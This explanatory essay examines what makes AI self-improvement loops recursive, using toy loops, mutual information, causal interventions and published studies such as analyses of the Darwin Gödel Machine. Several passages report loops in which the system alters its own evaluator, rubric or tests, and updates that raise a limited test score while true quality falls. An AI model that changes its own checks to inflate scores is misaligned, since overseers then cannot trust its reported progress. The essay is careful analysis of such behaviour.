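# What makes an AI self-improvement loop recursive: statistical dependence and causal change

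## What is an AI self-improvement loop, and what does "recursive" add?

An AI self-improvement loop is a procedure that proposes changes to an AI system, tests the changed versions and keeps some of them. One pass through these steps is a round. The changes can be to the system's written instructions, its tools, its stored notes, the code that connects these, or the numerical weights of the underlying model. Researchers usually call such a loop recursive when the changes it keeps make the system better at producing later changes. Many useful loops don't do this. For example, a fixed procedure run five hundred times can turn a bad program into a good one without getting any better at improving programs.

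Recursive and non-recursive self-improvement loops are hard to tell apart from outside because both produce rising scores. We can test statistically whether what happened in one round predicts what happens in the next, or test causally whether changing one round would change how the next improvement is made. These tests can give different results, which causes much of the trouble with the word "recursive".

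### One round of a coding agent

A program that fixes software bugs can be built around a large language model, which by itself only turns text into more text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls such a system an agent once it runs in a cycle: it reads files and tool outputs, picks an action, checks the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The survey uses "harness" for everything around the model that makes this cycle possible, meaning the instructions, the tool definitions, the memory and the code that decides when to stop. People can read and edit the harness, and so can the agent, which makes this an especially concrete case of a machine rewriting itself.

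Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the agent has a practice set of 100 old bugs, each with tests that fail until somebody fixes the bug, and that it currently fixes 40. A round then goes like this:

1. The improver proposes a change. Here the improver is the same model in the same harness with a different assignment: read the transcripts of failed attempts and suggest an edit. It finds that the agent kept opening the wrong files, and it writes a new search tool.
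2. The evaluator scores the change. It runs the agent with the new tool on the 100 bugs and counts 47 fixes.
3. The loop keeps or rejects the change. Since 47 beats 40, the tool stays, and the next round starts from an agent that has it. Another proposal, an instruction to write longer plans, scored 38, so the loop throws it away.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses $S_t$ for the system retained at round $t$, $I_t$ for the improver and $J_t$ for the judge, which is the evaluator in the story above. The improver produces candidates, the judge gives each candidate $c$ a score $r(c)$, and a promotion rule decides whether $c$ replaces the incumbent. When the paper needs to distinguish the improver from the rest of the retained system, it uses $S_t$ for only the rest. This includes the solver, the part whose task performance the loop is meant to raise.

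A change can pass the promotion rule without being an improvement. The score is the candidate's true quality plus an error, $r(c) = u(c) + e(c)$, so a loop that always takes the higher score also favors lucky errors. Chen and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which every proposal is only as good as the starting system. With 99 such proposals and independent errors, the loop still accepts about 4.2 of them on average, and if the errors follow a bell curve, its recorded score rises by an average of 2.51 standard deviations. For the bug-fixing agent, with noise of five points, the score would rise from 40 to just above 52. The expected gain on bugs not used in the selection, with an unbiased grader, is zero. Real loops will not match these figures, because errors on a shared set of tasks tend to be correlated. If every candidate had the same error, the loop would accept nothing. Still,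 a count of accepted edits is weak evidence of improvement.

The solver uses the new search tool to find the file with the bug in it. The improver runs in the same harness, so it can also use the tool the next time it searches the agent's code and transcripts for something to change. If the tool helps it make better edits, then round one has made the improver better for round two. If the improver were instead a separate program with its own harness, which nobody edits, the tool would still raise the solver's score from 40 to 47 in round one, just as it does in the shared harness, but the improver would stay the same.

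Changes therefore differ in what they alter as well as in how much they help. A correction to a single answer does not last beyond the task. A persistent change, as Chen and colleagues call it, alters something that later tasks will use, such as notes, tools or weights. A structural change alters the improver, and a criterion change alters the evaluator or the definition of success. The shared search tool is both persistent and structural. A criterion change can also make scores incomparable. If the agent rewrites the tests, a score of 47 before the rewrite and 60 after it are not on the same scale. Chen and colleagues state explicitly that permission to edit the improver is not evidence that the edited improver works better.

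The bug fixer is made up, but similar systems exist. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts them by the layer they modify. Self-Refine and Reflexion change only the text that the model reads, by having it criticise its own attempts. SkillRL builds a library of reusable skills. GENOME applies evolutionary operations to a set of add-on weights. STOP, Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine make the deepest changes to the harness by rewriting their own orchestration code, the program that controls what the model does and when.

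### Where the idea came from

The classic statement is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The argument takes up one paragraph of a monograph mostly about memory, recall and meaning in neural networks, and it does not divide the process into rounds. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* spells out the step Good left implicit, in which a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its predecessor at AI research, among other things.

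Zhang and colleagues report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined recursive self-improvement in his 2001 and 2007 writings on "seed AI" as self-improvement that expands the capacity to improve, not just performance on tasks. A seed AI is a starting system that people build so that it can improve itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports that Yudkowsky called the contrasting case "non-recursive optimization", in which one component of the system optimises a different component. The bug fixer whose improver is in a separate, unchanged program is an example.

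A standard test case for the contrast is an optimising compiler, a program that translates source code into fast machine code, run on its own source code. The output is a faster compiler, but further passes add little. Yampolskiy imagines a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and none after a few more. In Yudkowsky's essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the compiler speeds itself up only once, which he compares to buying a single bond and not reinvesting the interest. The gains stop because the compiler runs faster but has no new methods for speeding up code.

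Returns of this sort can exist without being sustained. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast Good's thesis as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, each fission sets off on average $k$ further fissions, and the reaction grows if $k$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. On the pessimistic view he sets out, work $w$ produces improvement that grows only as $\log(w)$, and putting that improvement back in gives $\log(w + \log(w))$. With $w = 1000$ and logarithms to base 2, the first result is 9.97 and the second is 9.98. The improvement does feed back into the process, but it makes almost no difference, so a forecast of an explosion needs much more than evidence that the loop is recursive.

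Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the strictest mathematical form of the idea. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the machine may rewrite any part of its own code if it can first prove formally that the rewrite is beneficial. In terms of the round above, the evaluator is a proof checker, and the promotion rule accepts only rewrites with a valid proof. "Any part" includes the procedure that searches for rewrites, so the machine can change its own improver. However, useful proofs of this kind are very hard to find. Yampolskiy groups Gödel machines with brute-force search over possible programs, an approach he calls theoretically optimal and computationally infeasible in practice. The modern systems that borrow the name don't require proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores instead, so lucky errors can affect which rewrites it promotes.

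These writers disagreed about what should count. Good discusses a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and he answers that it could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. Yampolskiy would not count this, because a system that buys more memory performs better without becoming better at improving itself. It would have to invent a faster kind of memory. He wants a system that "gets better at getting better". He also says that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns and make improvements that grow with time, which makes an intelligence explosion part of the definition. It seems better to define recursion without requiring an explosion. Otherwise, a loop whose improver doubled in effectiveness and then reached a limit would not count as recursive.

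### The label in 2026

In 2015 Yampolskiy wrote that no working software of this kind was known to exist. The phrase has since become much more common. Chen and colleagues searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026, and found 173 records. Of these, 153 date from 2026, including 106 from 1 September or later. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, held a workshop on the subject in 2026. According to its abstract, the workshop would cover "loops that actually get better" and can show it.

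A search for a phrase finds only work that uses the phrase. Another survey chose 20 representative works on self-improvement, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, and only 2 of the 20 appear among the 173 records. Some of the jump must therefore be a change in what people call their work, but the amount of work has also grown. In their main search, which covered seven lines of research on self-improvement under any name, Chen, Wang and Qu found a handful of papers per quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

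The label also covers very different things, so readers can't infer much from it alone about what happened between one round and the next. Forethought uses it "very inclusively", whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does most of it. The ICLR abstract lists both agents that rewrite their own code and robots whose software patches its controllers from a stream of sensor data, though patching a controller doesn't require the patching procedure to improve. Chen, Wang and Qu reserve the term "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that modify the criteria or the machinery of improvement with no fixed outside anchor, and they find that nearly all of their 1,250 papers study something more modest. Of the 90 studies in the arXiv search that describe their own loops as recursive self-improvement, only 26 claim to have produced a better improver.

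### Seeing a value and setting it

We need two ideas from outside AI, one from probability and one from the study of causes, to describe more exactly what happens between rounds.

Two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are statistically independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Formally, $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y)$ for every pair of values. If this equation fails for any pair, they are dependent. In a self-improvement loop, $X$ might be whether round one kept its edit and $Y$ the number of points gained in round two.

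Mutual information measures how dependent two quantities are:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The unit is the bit. The fraction compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the quantities were independent.

If you toss two fair coins separately, each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4, which equals the product 1/2 × 1/2. Every fraction is therefore 1, its logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0 bits. If you instead toss only the first coin and lay the second down to match it, two outcomes remain, both heads and both tails, each with probability 1/2. Each fraction is then 1/2 divided by 1/4, which is 2, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the mutual information is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1 bit. Seeing either coin now tells you which face the other shows. If the second coin matches the first only nine times in ten,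 the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent, so it detects any form of dependence, linear or not.

However, swapping $X$ and $Y$ in the formula doesn't change the result. The mutual information between the coins would still be 1 bit if the first coin had copied the second, or if someone had tossed a third coin out of sight and set both coins to match it. Mutual information can therefore show that two variables are statistically dependent, but not why.

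The "why" needs the idea of an intervention. Think of a barometer on a kitchen wall. Say that air pressure is low on 30% of days, that the needle tracks it faithfully, and that it rains on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others. Somebody who sees the needle at "low" should expect rain with probability 0.8. Now let somebody open the case each morning and push the needle to "low" by hand. It will rain on 31% of those days (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), the same as on any day picked at random, because the needle has no effect on the sky. Judea Pearl's notation for this, which most work on causation now uses, keeps the two situations apart:

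$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{needle} = \text{low}) = 0.8 \qquad P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{needle} = \text{low})) = 0.31$$

The expression on the left describes days when the needle happened to read "low", and the one on the right describes days when somebody set it to "low" regardless of the pressure. $X$ has a causal influence on $Y$ if setting $X$ to different values, without intervening on anything else, gives different probabilities for $Y$. In ordinary use, the needle and the rain have about 0.35 bits of mutual information. If somebody sets the needle by a coin toss each morning, they have none.

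One way to test whether one thing causes another is to set the first yourself and see whether the second changes. A medical trial does this by assigning a drug at random, so that the patients' condition can't influence who takes it. In a self-improvement loop, the equivalent is to change what a round inherits from earlier rounds. For example, you could take the new search tool away from the improver, leave it with the solver, and see what the next round produces. An ordinary log of a run contains no interventions like this, only observations such as which improver the loop had in round ten and how many points the solver gained.

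We need to decide what must pass from one round to the next for a loop to count as recursive. It could be a better solver, a record of past attempts, a different improver, or a better one. We also need a way to tell whether it has passed.

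## How does recursion differ from running the same optimiser again and again?

A loop small enough to work out by hand shows the difference. Let θ be the solver's error, which starts at 1 and would be 0 for a perfect solver. Each round multiplies θ by a factor c, which represents the improver. At c = 0.9, a round removes 10% of the remaining error, and a lower c removes more. For simplicity, assume that every proposed change works and that the evaluator makes no mistakes.

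Loop A keeps c at 0.9 for good. Its error falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729.

Loop B follows a schedule written before the run started. The schedule multiplies the error by 0.9 in round one, 0.81 in round two and 0.6561 in round three, so the error falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.729 and then 0.478.

Loop C also starts at 0.9, but it works out each later factor from its own results. After a round it divides the new error by the old one and multiplies the current factor by that ratio:

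$$\theta_{t+1} = c_t\,\theta_t \qquad\qquad c_{t+1} = c_t \times \frac{\theta_{t+1}}{\theta_t}$$

In loop C, round one cuts the error from 1 to 0.9, a ratio of 0.9, so the next factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Round two achieves a ratio of 0.81, so the factor after that is 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.6561. These factors are the same as those in loop B's timetable, so nobody could tell B from C using only their logs, even if the logs recorded every factor and error to any number of decimals.

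The loops differ in what they would have done if round one had gone differently. Suppose someone undoes the first round's progress by resetting θ to 1 before the loop picks its next factor. Loop A uses 0.9 again, as it would have without the reset. Loop B uses 0.81, because its timetable sets that factor for round two. Loop C computes a ratio of 1, because the error is back where it started, so its next factor is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 instead of 0.81.

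| | Loop A (fixed factor) | Loop B (timetable) | Loop C (own results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, undisturbed | 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 0.9, 0.729, 0.478 | 0.9, 0.729, 0.478 |
| Round-two factor, undisturbed | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Round-two factor after the reset | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The reset also does more damage to loop C over time. In A and B, the error stays 11% higher than it would have been without the reset, however long the loop runs. In C, it is 23% higher after round two, 52% higher after round three and 132% higher after round four, because the loop has lost some of its ability to improve as well as some of its progress.

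If the reset comes just after loop C has computed its second factor, the loop still uses 0.81 and looks exactly like B. So anyone running this test on a real system has to know when the improver reads the previous round's results.

### Why influence between rounds is not enough

Round one causally affects round two in all three loops. In loop A, for example, resetting θ to 1 after round one leaves an error of 0.9 after round two instead of 0.81. But nobody would call loop A recursive, since it does the same thing every round.

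Loop A is a small case of gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Gradient descent finds the direction in which the error falls fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats from the new position. On the curve $f(\theta) = \theta^2/2$ the slope at θ is θ, so a step of 0.1 times the slope moves θ to θ − 0.1θ = 0.9θ. Each step builds on the one before it, but the rule for taking steps never improves. If causal influence between rounds were enough for recursive self-improvement, every ordinary training run would qualify.

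For a loop to be recursive, earlier rounds have to change the improver itself, which here means changing c. An effect on the next round's gain is not enough. In loop A, the second round removes 0.09 of error in an undisturbed run and 0.1 after the reset, but only because the undisturbed run has less error left to remove.

Loop B's improver does get better every round, but the improvement doesn't depend on what the system has achieved. Engineers often build loops like this on purpose, for instance by changing the step size of gradient descent on a fixed schedule. A company that put a newer model into its improver every quarter would also be running such a loop, if the newer models came from outside it.

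Real loops can combine their own work with outside help. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics project that reported about two human repairs to the harness for every skill change the loop accepted. If a loop like that started to improve faster, the repairs would be one obvious explanation. Yampolskiy calls it "indirect" recursive improvement when humans and software work together on the next version, and reserves "direct" for a system that makes all the modifications itself. Requiring the system to make all of them seems too strict. If an engineer lowered loop C's factor slightly in round two, the rest of the factor would still depend on what the loop had achieved, and a reset would still reveal that dependence.

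### Which part does a round change?

Chen and colleagues sort loops by the part they alter, using four kinds of change: task-local, persistent, structural and criterion. These correspond fairly directly to the arithmetic.

With a task-local change, θ falls while the system works on one problem and returns to 1 for the next. This happens when a model samples twenty answers and returns the most common one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such extra computation, which typically has no effect after the answer is produced, from methods that update stored prompts, memory or weights. The survey also notes that one can provide input for the other. If the system trains on the answer that most of its twenty samples agreed on, the extra computation has a lasting effect.

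Loop A makes only persistent changes, because θ stays at its lower value and later work starts from a better solver. Loops B and C also make structural changes, because they change c as well.

A criterion change alters how error is measured. Suppose loop A's evaluator reports the true error in round one, 90% of it in round two and 65.61% of it in round three. The recorded errors are then 0.9, 0.729 and 0.478, the same as for B and C, but the true error after round three is still 0.729. A fixed outside reference would reveal the discrepancy immediately. Among the 90 studies that describe their own loops as recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues count 14 in which the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of these report no fixed outside reference governing the changes.

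Most of the 90 change something that lasts, and only 4 make only task-local changes. In 52 the loop alters part of the system that runs it, in 25 it alters a component that the system later uses, and in 13 it works on a separate target. Self-modification is therefore common in this literature, but it is weak evidence of recursion, since B and C both change their improver and only one of them does so because of its own results.

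Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, make a similar distinction between local improvement, persistent adaptation and "recursive development". They argue that a coding agent that revises its own orchestration code has made a persistent change, and that whether this is also recursive development depends on how it affects later update procedures. That seems right. But they also count changes to the evaluator as recursive development, even though a more lenient evaluator accepts more proposals without making any of them better.

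Gong and colleagues separately rate how much of the loop runs without outside intervention, which they call loop closure. This rating can't tell B from C. Once somebody has entered the timetable, loop B can run for a year with no human involved, but its improver's actions still won't depend on what the solver has achieved.

Yampolskiy classifies self-modifying systems by what their changes accomplish. The lowest level is modification without improvement, as when some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection but still do exactly what they did before. The next is weak self-improvement. His example is a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate solutions and keeps those that score well. The solutions improve while the algorithm itself stays much the same. Only the top level, recursive improvement, requires a system to get better at making improvements. Even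 a virus that rewrites all its code belongs at the lowest level, so the amount of code a system changes doesn't show whether it is recursive.

### Buying more of the same

A system that only buys more memory is harder to classify than it first appears. Yampolskiy doesn't count it as recursive, and he says the same of gaining faster processors, sharper sensors or more network bandwidth.

Suppose loop A, which multiplies the error by a fixed factor of 0.9 at each step, buys more computing time, so that it takes one step in round one, two in round two and four in round three. Two steps multiply the error by 0.81 and four multiply it by 0.6561. The errors at the end of the three rounds are therefore 0.9, 0.729 and 0.478, so its log matches those of B and C. The original loop A, taking one step per round, would reach the same final error after seven rounds, because both versions take seven steps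 in total.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) plots the performance a system can reach against the computation it may spend, with any hints or other extra information held fixed, and calls the whole curve the system's grasp. Spending more computation moves the system along this curve, while training can change the curve. The loop that buys computing time has moved along its curve, and per step it is no better in round three than in round one.

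Two complications remain. The first arises if the loop pays for computing time out of what its solver earns. Forcing θ back to 1 then cuts the loop's income, so the next round gets fewer steps and the reset test gives the same result as it did for loop C. To find out whether the method has improved, the tester must give both versions the same budget.

The other is that extra memory can change what an improver can do. With little memory, the bug fixer's improver might read only the last page of a failed attempt's transcript, but with more it could read the whole transcript and find where the attempt first went wrong. Yampolskiy's verdict holds if memory is a resource we give the improver, but it is much less clear that it holds if memory is part of the improver.

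### Isn't loop C a fixed rule as well?

There is a serious objection to the whole distinction. Put loop C's first equation into its second, and the ratio $\theta_{t+1}/\theta_t$ turns into $c_t$, so the next factor is simply $c_t^2$. The whole loop then fits into one map on the pair (θ, c):

$$G(\theta, c) = (c\,\theta,\; c^2)$$

Applying G three times from (1, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.81), (0.729, 0.6561) and (0.478, 0.430). G is the same in every round, so loop C is a fixed rule applied repeatedly, just like loop A, except that its state has two numbers. Any program that rewrites itself also runs under a fixed rule, because the processor underneath follows the same instruction cycle throughout. On this view, "the improver changed" only means that part of the state changed and somebody decided to call that part an improver.

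Sunehag proves a general version of this. He stores each improvement procedure as a table of instructions, next to the data it works on. A fixed program, called an interpreter, reads the table, carries out the instructions, and writes the next table and data, so a procedure can replace its own code. His Proposition C.21 shows that a single interpreter can reproduce every finite history of this kind that fits a format fixed in advance. The work at each stage is at most a fixed polynomial in the number of steps simulated and the lengths of the table, data, inputs and output.

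The objection is mathematically correct, but I don't think it matters much, because a fixed overall rule exists for all three loops. (For loop B, the state has to include the round number.) The existence of such a rule therefore can't show that C is the same as A in the respect that matters, which is whether the improver gets better because of the loop's own work. That can happen under a rule that never changes. Yampolskiy, whose standard is demanding, leaves open whether some parts of a recursively self-improving program, such as its goals or its verification module, must stay the same from one generation to the next.

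The compact formula G also loses information, because it gives the next factor as c² and omits θ. A program that squares its factor each round without using the error would leave the same log as loop C. But if we reset θ to 1 after round one, this program uses 0.81 next, while loop C uses 0.9. The program's improver depends on its own earlier state and not on the solver, so only resetting c would reveal that dependence. G correctly predicts every undisturbed run of both programs, but gets loop C wrong once somebody intervenes. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires the original pair of equations, which specify what the loop computes each quantity from.

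### Declaring the boundary first

The reply to the objection works only if someone draws the line between improver and solver before the run. Otherwise, they could draw it afterwards to get almost any result they wanted. For example, they could classify loop C as non-recursive by counting c as part of the solver and calling the fixed rule "multiply by the latest ratio" the real improver. They could also give loop A a changing improver by describing the improver as the distance it moves θ in a round. That distance falls from 0.1 to 0.09 to 0.081, and it does depend on the loop's own progress, although the improver described this way gets worse each round.

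Sunehag's result assumes that the system's outer boundary, its input channels and the format for storing its state are fixed in advance. Even then, the interpreter's own work can change which of two procedures takes less computation. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that an old procedure takes 100 steps and has a 10-line table, and that its successor takes 80 steps and has a 50-line table. The successor is faster when run directly, but an interpreter that reads the whole table at every step has to read 4,000 lines for the successor and 1,000 for the old procedure. Sunehag therefore says that anyone who claims a saving in computation should check it by running both procedures on the same interpreter.

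Whether a loop changes its source code seems a poor test of whether it is recursive. A programmer can write c = 0.9 in the program or keep the 0.9 in a separate data file, and the loop behaves identically. It would be odd if moving that number between files decided whether the loop was recursive. Yampolskiy does put source code in the definition, suggesting that RSI be read as "recursive source-code improvement", because a system could end up replacing most of its code, which makes it unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to.

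### How much of this is convention?

Much of recursion is running the same optimiser again and again, as one of Sunehag's examples shows. A catalogue lists all sixteen four-bit words in arbitrary order, and a program has to find where 0000 is. It splits the entries by their first bit, splits the group that starts with 0 by the second bit, and continues until 0000 is alone, keeping both groups at every split. The next search, for 1000, can start from the group that the first search set aside. Each of four such rounds makes two more words quick to find, and the rounds take 735, 598, 525 and 484 instructions. If somebody undoes round one's first split before round two, round two takes 735 instructions instead of 598.

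Sunehag counts this as a small, finite case of recursive improvement, and by his definition it is one. Yet the program is the same in every round, and only the index of sorted groups has changed. Sunehag treats the index as part of the system whose later efficiency he measures. Somebody else could call the program the improver and the index its product, in which case an unchanging improver has moved on to a smaller part of the job. Both would accept the figure of 735 but disagree about how to classify the index.

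The choices of line, budget and machine are conventions in this sense, but what happens after the reset is not. With c declared as the improver, the next factor is 0.81 in loop B and 0.9 in loop C, however we describe the loops. If we draw the line elsewhere, we are asking a different question, which also has a definite answer.

Some divisions between improver and solver are also easier to test than others. When Chen and colleagues analyse claims about better improvers, they assume that any improver can work with any solver state, as if the improver were a separate module. That is true of the arithmetic loops, where any c can multiply any θ, and roughly true of the bug fixer if its improver has its own copy of the harness. The assumption is much less natural for a model whose weights both solve the tasks and propose the changes, because it has no part that an experimenter could isolate as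 the improver. The experimenter can partly get around this by copying the whole model and using one version to propose changes to another. Sunehag's definition of recursive gain doesn't require dividing the system, because it compares how well the whole system and its successor make a further improvement.

Before the first round of a study, researchers should write down what counts as the improver, what budget it gets and which evaluator will score it. This makes their claim of recursion falsifiable. If they pick out the improver after seeing the results, they can nearly always find some part of the system that changed along with the score.

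## Is statistical dependence between rounds enough, or even required?

The simplest statistical test of recursion needs only scores. Run the loop many times from the beginning, note the gain in round one, $G_1$, and the gain in round two, $G_2$, and call the loop recursive if the two gains have any mutual information:

$$I(G_1;G_2) > 0$$

The test could also use the change itself, such as which edit the loop kept, instead of $G_1$, and it could compare any two neighbouring rounds. We can treat the test as a candidate definition without attributing it to anyone.

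The test has some appeal. It doesn't require us to separate the improver from the solver, and mutual information detects any form of dependence. It also correctly rules out a procedure that writes a new program each round without looking at its earlier attempts. If we count the quality of each attempt as that round's gain, the gains are independent, so their mutual information is zero.

Wang's (2018) model in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* comes fairly close to it. Wang takes a finite set of programs, each of which can write other programs in the set. The current program writes a candidate, which replaces it if the candidate has a better score. For simplicity, Wang assumes that what a program writes depends only on which program it is, not on the run's history. This makes the sequence of programs a Markov chain, a random process whose next state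 depends only on its present one.

Successive states of a Markov chain are usually dependent, but for recursion Wang also requires that the programs differ in how good they are at producing later programs. One example has four programs, p1 to p4, and the goal is to reach p1. Program p3 picks any of the four with equal probability, while p2 picks p1 three times out of four. Wang scores each program by the expected number of steps to the goal, which is 8/3 from p3 and 4/3 from p2. A loop that moves from p3 to p2 has therefore become better at improving itself.

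If every program in the example instead picks at random, as p3 does, reaching p1 takes four steps on average from any of the other three, so none of them is a better improver than the rest. Suppose the loop starts at p4 and keeps any program that ranks higher, and its gain is the number of places it moves up. If the first round gains nothing, the second gains 1.5 places on average. If the first gains two places, the second gains 0.25 on average, because only one place is left. The two gains have 0.42 bits of mutual information, so the loop passes the test, even though it only picks at random from the same programs each round and keeps the best one so far.

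In this example, round one influences round two only by leaving less to improve, as in loop A, so a large first gain makes the second smaller rather than larger. Mutual information is the same whether one round helps the next or harms it. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) make a similar point about living systems in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. They construct two controllers with identical information profiles, one of which regulates its environment successfully while the other does the opposite.

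Published definitions of recursive self-improvement tend to focus on the improver. Niu and colleagues define it by whether a change that the loop keeps alters how the loop produces the next improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) compares an updated training procedure with its predecessor by giving both the same starting learner and the same resources. Sunehag requires that varying some part of the system would change how the system produces its successor. None of these conditions mentions a correlation between rounds.

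### Gains with a common cause

Two rounds can also have dependent gains when neither round affects the other. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a run uses a strong or a weak base model. With the strong model, each round has a 0.9 chance of a large gain and a 0.1 chance of a small one. With the weak model, these chances are reversed. Given the result of the coin flip, the two rounds' gains are independent.

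| | Large gain in round two | Small gain in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain in round one | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Small gain in round one | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The gains agree in 82% of runs and have about 0.32 bits of mutual information. Somebody who sees a large gain in round one should expect another with probability 0.82. But suppose an experimenter gives every run a large first gain by inserting an edit prepared in advance, and that this edit affects nothing else that matters for round two. The coin still decides which model the run uses, so the chance of a large second gain is 0.5:

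$$P(G_2 = \text{large} \mid G_1 = \text{large}) = 0.82 \qquad P(G_2 = \text{large} \mid do(G_1 = \text{large})) = 0.5$$

The base model plays the same role here as air pressure in the barometer example. If the log records which model each run used, we can look at the strong-model runs separately, and the dependence disappears. Among those runs, round two has a large gain 90% of the time, whatever happened in round one. However, rounds usually also share the same tasks, evaluator and starting instructions, and nobody records how well these and the base model suit one another.

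Some loops also deliberately share a growing body of results. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific discovery agent of the same name that keeps a single population of candidate programs and a history of everything it has tried. The agent chooses how many candidates to generate before it reassesses its progress. Its search method stays fixed while it generates them, and afterwards it can revise the method or keep it.

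One stretch can therefore influence the next in two ways, by leaving better programs in the population and by prompting the agent to revise its method. If the agent keeps the same method, the population still links the two stretches, so their results could be strongly dependent even though the improver hasn't changed. The mutual information between their gains combines both influences.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) used logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own orchestration code, to compare each modified agent with the "parent" it came from. In the main run, a parent that scored ten points higher tended to have a child that scored 6.5 points higher. Inheritance explains this strong dependence between generations, because the child keeps most of its parent's code.

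If better agents were also better at making edits, the score change from parent to child should grow with the parent's quality. He found no sign of this. The estimated slope was −0.15 (confidence interval −0.35 to +0.02). He measured quality and change on separate halves of the tasks so that the same chance errors couldn't affect both. This doesn't prove that no descendant ever became a better improver. But a dependence test on the scores would have given a clearly positive result, even though the more relevant comparison found no sign that better agents made better edits.

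### A loop in which nothing helps

Selection can produce rising scores and dependent gains without any real progress. The clearest case is the loop described earlier, which Chen and colleagues call the null-loop benchmark. No proposal in it is better than the starting system, but some are accepted because scoring errors happen to raise their scores.

The number of acceptances follows from a simple count. By round $t$ the loop has scored $t + 1$ systems, including the first, and since their errors are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest one. The newest proposal therefore wins with probability $1/(t+1)$, and the expected number of acceptances over 99 rounds is

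$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

The figure is 2.9 with 25 proposals and 6.5 with 1,000. The false gain in the recorded score depends on how many candidates the loop scores, not on the number of rounds, so scoring 99 candidates in one round and keeping the best would inflate the score just as much.

The rounds of a null loop can be dependent or independent, depending on what we measure. Acceptance in one round is independent of acceptance in the next, because the order of the earlier errors doesn't affect the chance that the newest is the highest. The sizes of the gains, however, are dependent. With normal errors, if the first round raises the recorded score by one standard deviation, the second proposal has a 34% chance of acceptance. If the first round raises it by three, the chance is only 11%, because the new incumbent's score probably includes a large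 positive error. This useless loop therefore passes a test for dependence only if the test uses gains rather than acceptances.

Real loops also keep many changes that make them worse. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), Gao, Qi and Cui ran a loop on question-answering and programming tasks with two language models. When the loop accepted any update with a higher validation score, an average of 46% of the accepted updates were worse than what they replaced. Requiring stronger statistical evidence before accepting an update reduced this to about 3%.

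Reusing the same validation tasks makes the problem worse, because later proposals can exploit peculiarities of those tasks, which links the errors in different rounds. Gao and colleagues' stricter rule corrects for this by raising the threshold when a task is likely to have come up before. Their loop also shows how easily dependence arises. The procedure that proposes updates is fixed, but it reads the history of the run, so any round can depend on all the earlier ones.

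A self-improvement loop can be worse than a null loop. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that accepted updates can raise the score on a limited test in every round while the true score falls.

### Selecting real improvements, and selecting which runs to count

Selection can also turn undirected changes into progress, as in natural selection. A simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its rules for picking parents and admitting agents to the archive, but used edits whose effects averaged zero, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. The median best score across simulated runs was 0.51, compared with 0.50 in the real run. For a version in which the initial agent makes all the edits, the simulated median was 0.44 and the real score was 0.39.

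He took the size of the variation and the noise from the same runs, so the match is not an independent prediction. The match shows that selection alone could explain the rising scores, but it doesn't rule out that the improver got better. Unlike in the null loop, the agents in this simulation become better at their tasks, though not at editing.

Researchers also select when they choose which results to look at, and this can create dependence between rounds. Suppose the gains in two rounds are independent, and each is large or small with equal probability. A team writes up only the runs with at least one large gain. Three equally likely combinations remain, and the gains in these runs have 0.25 bits of mutual information. A large second gain always follows a small first one, so it can look as if the small gain in the first round led to the improvement in the second.

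He's analysis contains a real example of the same effect within a single round. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes gives an agent a goal that its designers wrote. One such goal is to run out of room for text less often. Only 18% of attempts with this goal produced a modified agent that worked and went through at least 50 test tasks, compared with 40% of other attempts. All the agents in that 18% had reduced the problem, so the goal looks very effective if only they are counted.

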